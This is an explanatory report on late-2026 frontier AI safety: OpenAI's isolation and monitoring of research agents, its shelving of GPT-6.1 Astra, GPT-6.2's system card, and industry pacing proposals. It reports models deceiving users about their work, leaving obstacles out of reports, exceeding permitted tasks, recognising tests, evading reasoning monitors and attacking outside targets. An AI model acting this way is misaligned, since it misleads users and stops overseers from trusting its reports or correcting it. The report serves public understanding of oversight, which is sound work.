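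OpenAI isolates models most strictly during research because it cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 gives three further reasons from the account: models at this stage have not finished their safety training, they take many actions that no person checks, and researchers sometimes use far more agents at once than a customer would. OpenAI's example was 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

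Internal use can involve enough agents to produce rare failures. If an agent exceeded its permissions in a hypothetical one task out of 10,000, an employee who gave it a few tasks a day would probably never see this happen, but 10,000 agents doing one task each would more likely than not produce at least one case. The July agents had also exchanged messages, so one agent's misconduct could spread to others.

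OpenAI also described a system called the Control Room, which can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, even in experiments that have no built-in way to stop. The system shortens only the last step of the response, after someone has decided to stop the model. On 20 September, most of the delay came earlier, between the first human check and that decision.

The move from research to internal deployment is the riskiest part of this plan. OpenAI stops relying mainly on isolation and relies more on alignment, just as the model gains access to the company's own code and systems. Its evidence for alignment comes largely from tests, and earlier tests missed the long-horizon model's failures. OpenAI now replays records of its coding agents' real work to see how a new model would behave, which should make the tests more realistic. It also monitors all frontier models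 in internal use.

It is less clear who is responsible for the final decision. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, wording that does not specify how often this happens.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The finished model fell short, and on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not go ahead with the release.

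The model was better than GPT-6 Astra in some ways. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, mentions that it had overcome earlier problems with "laziness". It did worse in two other areas:

- It more often deceived users about its work. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.
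- It tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do, without checking back with the user.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. The reports include neither test scores nor the required standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

Overstepping is worse when the agent also hides what it did, because the user may not know there is anything to undo. If the agent reports it honestly, the user can undo the damage and change the instructions. A persistent agent that finishes more of its tasks will have more opportunities to overstep. Jain spoke of a trade-off in any work on safety and alignment, and reducing the model's "laziness" may have made it less restrained, though OpenAI did not say so.

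OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept a finished model off the market, which the biological precautions of 2025 had not done. OpenAI announced the decision on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Competition was a reason to release the model, so it cannot explain why OpenAI held the model back.

Legal and reputational concerns are more plausible alternative explanations. A Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week, and Florida had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew to be more deceptive than its predecessor would have given its opponents strong evidence against it. The test results are still the best explanation for why OpenAI shelved this model, but it might have applied a lower standard had it been under less scrutiny at the time.

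Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a limited sacrifice. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI still sold a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. Further training is a sensible way to repair a fault, but it can also teach a model to hide the fault from the tests, so a good score afterwards needs support from other evidence.

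### What OpenAI published about GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Bloomberg noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market listing, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

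According to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents at work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported what they had done.

These results suggest that OpenAI largely corrected the tendency to exceed permission, at least to the level of the last model it had released. The evidence on honesty is worse. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed partly because of how it reported its work to users, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in one important part of that reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but we can't tell how much better from a comparison with GPT-6 Astra.

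GPT-6 Astra is also a modest standard for safe behavior. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI published a study of how often models carried out attacks nobody had requested. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters and monitoring should prevent many such attacks in ordinary use, but a model that behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra may depend heavily on those protections.

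Two other findings make the good results less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. In its September guidelines, OpenAI had recommended tracking this recognition and setting a level at which it would block a model. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that alignment tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is "losing ground". This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it, because a model could get the same score by having fewer faults or by hiding them well.

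OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses the day before it published an account in which monitoring is one of the main protections at every stage before release. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI responded to the model's abilities by increasing its monitoring and strengthening the isolation of its internal training and evaluation.

Because of that threshold, the reporting fault matters more inside OpenAI than outside it. The system card describes how a model that does AI research could alter test results or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. The work might look ordinary and cause no immediate harm, but researchers could then use it to build the safeguards for the next model. A customer who receives an incomplete report may lose an afternoon's work, while an omission in a report to an OpenAI researcher could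 affect a decision about whether the next model is safe to train.

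## Slowing development itself: the pacing proposals (July–December 2026)

A restricted release limits what outsiders can do with a model, but it does not protect anyone from a model that attacks other companies during training or misleads the researchers using it to build its successor. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading developers began to argue that companies should also build new models more slowly.

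Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The news outlet KEYT put the number at nearly 1,400 and described the letter as an appeal to the US government to regulate the companies. Regulation could make all the companies slow down, which employees could not do by appealing to their own employers.

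### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation. He thought this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

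Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind between competitors raise legal problems.
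3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and protect each model, and that outsiders should confirm they had. He was not asking companies to stop training models.

Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

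This is much like OpenAI's argument for learning by deployment, since both assume that researchers learn about dangerous systems mainly from real examples. It is a good argument about alignment research, but Amodei also wants more time for public debate, which people could have used in 2023. In a June 2026 essay, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, they would have gained a lot from an early start.

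### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

METR tested Amodei's first reason using Anthropic's data on training and computing power, its test results for unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November.

Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model, using its own version of Epoch AI's index. METR estimated that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

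METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's progress without AI would have sped up to only about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than 1.9. Researchers still used the models mostly as assistants.

In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

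Anthropic's estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, had been 1.7. METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. An estimate based only on released models would therefore have understated the acceleration.

METR's figure could still be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also have to take METR's word for much of the finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive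 and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right about the roadmap, publishing the details would have increased the danger the report describes.

The report supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. It also shows that Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, though it based this on a forecast.

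### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives many of the details:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |
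| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block release, training or internal use | Has promised the US government early access to its most capable models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | A much more capable model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps develop later ones | Waits 14 days |
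| Pacing the frontier | Developers may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved too | Has delayed its next model |

A law of this kind would regulate a developer's internal work, before any customer is involved. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, because it did not want to be the only developer bound by such a promise. Amodei was now asking for a law that would bind every frontier developer.

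Anthropic's most expensive voluntary step was to postpone the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The company wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

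Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects would continue during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

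Anthropic also paused some releases, though press accounts differ on how many. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today reports that it applies to "some" frontier models. Both refer to general release, meaning sale to the public, so the pause does not withdraw models already on sale and seems to let Anthropic use new ones internally or give them to selected partners. The pause will last until the company can better detect and prevent misuse, but as with Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic has given no measurable standard for ending it.

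Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of a lead that size, so American developers could delay once by this much without losing their lead over China, but not many times. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a real difference, and Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year. A delay at one company gives society no extra time if its competitors carry on.

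Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after going public. Its share price rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise does not prove that investors approved, since many things move a share price, but they evidently did not punish the company much. How much the delay costs Anthropic will depend on whether customers switch to a competitor's newer model in 2027.

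The delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than the essays, because Anthropic gave up time that it says is valuable. The amount of time is hard to know, since a company that needs its engineers to repair 18,000 security issues might have started late anyway. Anthropic will also judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Its Roadmap deadline for a policy proposal on the pace of development is the same month.

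### How a waiting period would work

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait applies whenever Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, staff may not use the model for research to make later models more capable, but they can use it for safety work as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

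A fixed wait between models has little effect while people do most of the research, but a much larger one if AI begins to shorten the interval between models. As an invented example, suppose a company needs 64 days to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed for the next, to 32 days, then 16, then 8. Ten generations would take about 128 days, and most of them would arrive in the last few weeks, too quickly for anyone to study them. If the company had to wait 14 days after each model before starting work on the next, the ten would take about 254 days. With a 90-day wait, they would take more than two and a half years.

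The example exaggerates the effect, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. It also assumes a speed-up far beyond anything METR found. But it explains why Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control.

At the current pace, Anthropic's own rule is a small burden on the company, because its researchers lose the newest assistant for two weeks and keep the previous one. The exemption for safety work could also be hard to police. OpenAI's InstructGPT came out of alignment research and was a better product, and research on a model's reliability may likewise make its successor more capable. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and which models advance the frontier.

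### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal in the same weeks. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on a capability level that none of them would pass until people could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

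To measure perplexity, a developer takes text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each correct next token. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the log-perplexity is −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n. A perfect predictor would score 0. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its internal code. Assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual, the scores correspond to these typical probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token:

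| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model whose mathematical results Pachocki calls groundbreaking | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which he expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do, but Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which score. Developers can therefore use the measure to judge when something new is likely, but not to decide what to test for.

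Pachocki was most worried about AI that does pretraining research. He had watched a model resolve one open mathematical problem after another, and thought a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He did not expect alignment and monitoring to keep up. He attributed most of OpenAI's acceleration in pretraining so far in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR had found AI to be the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it was measuring progress on a broader set of abilities.

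He listed several weaknesses of perplexity himself. Companies test on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Some text is impossible to predict, which puts an unknown limit on how good a score can get. As models approach that limit, a small improvement in score may mean a larger gain in intelligence. If so, thresholds set at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence.

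The score also misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored much like GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, and the limit would have to rely heavily on those. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's head of AI.

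Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the proposal further on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it became far too intelligent for people to understand. They therefore wanted to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to let society relax the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

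Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a considerable change of emphasis from 2025, when the company argued that deployment aids safety. Altman admitted in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

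OpenAI had recently experienced the disadvantage of slowing down alone. The essay cites the September halt in training and complains that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A common limit would reduce that disadvantage, so OpenAI has both safety and commercial reasons to want one.

Neither Pachocki nor the later essay specifies the first limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI gives governments no specific role and does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wants a regulator to decide, while OpenAI would leave it to an agreement among developers. Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, so the two proposals could be combined. But a voluntary limit would be weakest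 when one company is close to passing it and believes a competitor already has.

### Models that may never be released

On 24 November, after speaking to more than two dozen people, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were more capable and harder to control than anything on sale. Its sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Some staff thought certain models should never be released, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

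The account relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results, so readers cannot tell how often the models did this. But it is consistent with what OpenAI had published a week earlier about GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to evade monitors in some tests.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The first remark is a fair objection to simply not releasing such models, because a model kept inside the company can still work on its successor, with fewer outsiders watching. Anthropic's pause in general release does not prevent this, and the 14-day wait prevents it only while the wait lasts.

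OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI began offering another version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT the day before the Axios article appeared.

### Rivals, the government and the critics

Altman and the leaders of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected it. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in September. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. An agreement would be less necessary if every company delayed models when its own tests required it, but outsiders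 and competitors would have to trust each company's judgement of those tests.

Google's support did not visibly slow its releases. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This does not prove that Google ignored safety, since pacing concerns how fast companies improve their models, not how many they release. But Google also took no visible step comparable to Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's halt.

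The US government preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes the accord as a framework with four layers of oversight and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce the accord. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections made legislation more likely. However, Trump still opposed broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, and he could veto a bill.

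Some critics think the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that only companies with "armies of lawyers" could comply, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also objected that Amodei's plan depends on a powerful, unchecked regulator. Amodei's September essay gives some support to the charge about competition, because he promised that coordination would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if all companies slow down together, the leaders keep their lead.

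On the other hand, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulation. A company interested only in protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite. Rules that apply only to frontier models also would not burden most start-ups, though they would make it more expensive to catch up with the leaders.

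Others thought the proposals far too weak. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said in September he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed with much of Amodei's legislation but thought companies could write risk assessments that satisfied the law without revealing much. He also objected that Amodei had never explained why he believed Anthropic could build such systems safely, or how it would find out if it could not.

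Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is a strong objection to a pause by American companies alone, but it does not apply to a pause that China joined and both sides could verify. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. His answer would show whether he mainly fears China's progress or thinks development should continue regardless.

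### What embedded evaluators can see

Nearly every claim in this dispute rests on information inside the companies, and embedded evaluators are meant to give outsiders access to it. Amodei based the idea on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also embed evaluators.

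On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz compared the terms with Altman's promise:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR chooses its priorities within that run. The two sides have yet to agree on a broader study of monitoring |
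| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

These are useful studies by capable organisations. METR can sample partly trained versions of the model and read the records of its monitors, which could reveal faults that OpenAI missed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

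But the evaluators can see much less than an employee can. They cannot read Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and wanted to investigate internal incidents. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal.

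Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. Their dismissal may have biased them, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and knew how such access works in practice. OpenAI described the agreements as pilots that fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, and did not mention Altman's promise.

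Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators too, but METR's report on the company's speed was a separate project that started before the September pledge. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully provided the promised access. Companies do have legitimate secrets, and an evaluator who moves between competitors could carry ideas from one to the other. Banks have the same problem with their supervisors, but those supervisors are bound by confidentiality and answer to a public authority, while the AI evaluators work under terms they negotiated with the companies they examine.

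Giving evaluators better access could help settle why a company makes a particular decision. OpenAI never published the test scores that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's own statement is the only evidence that no incident prompted the November delay. An evaluator with access to scores, incident records and internal discussions could confirm or contradict both accounts. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results influence release decisions.
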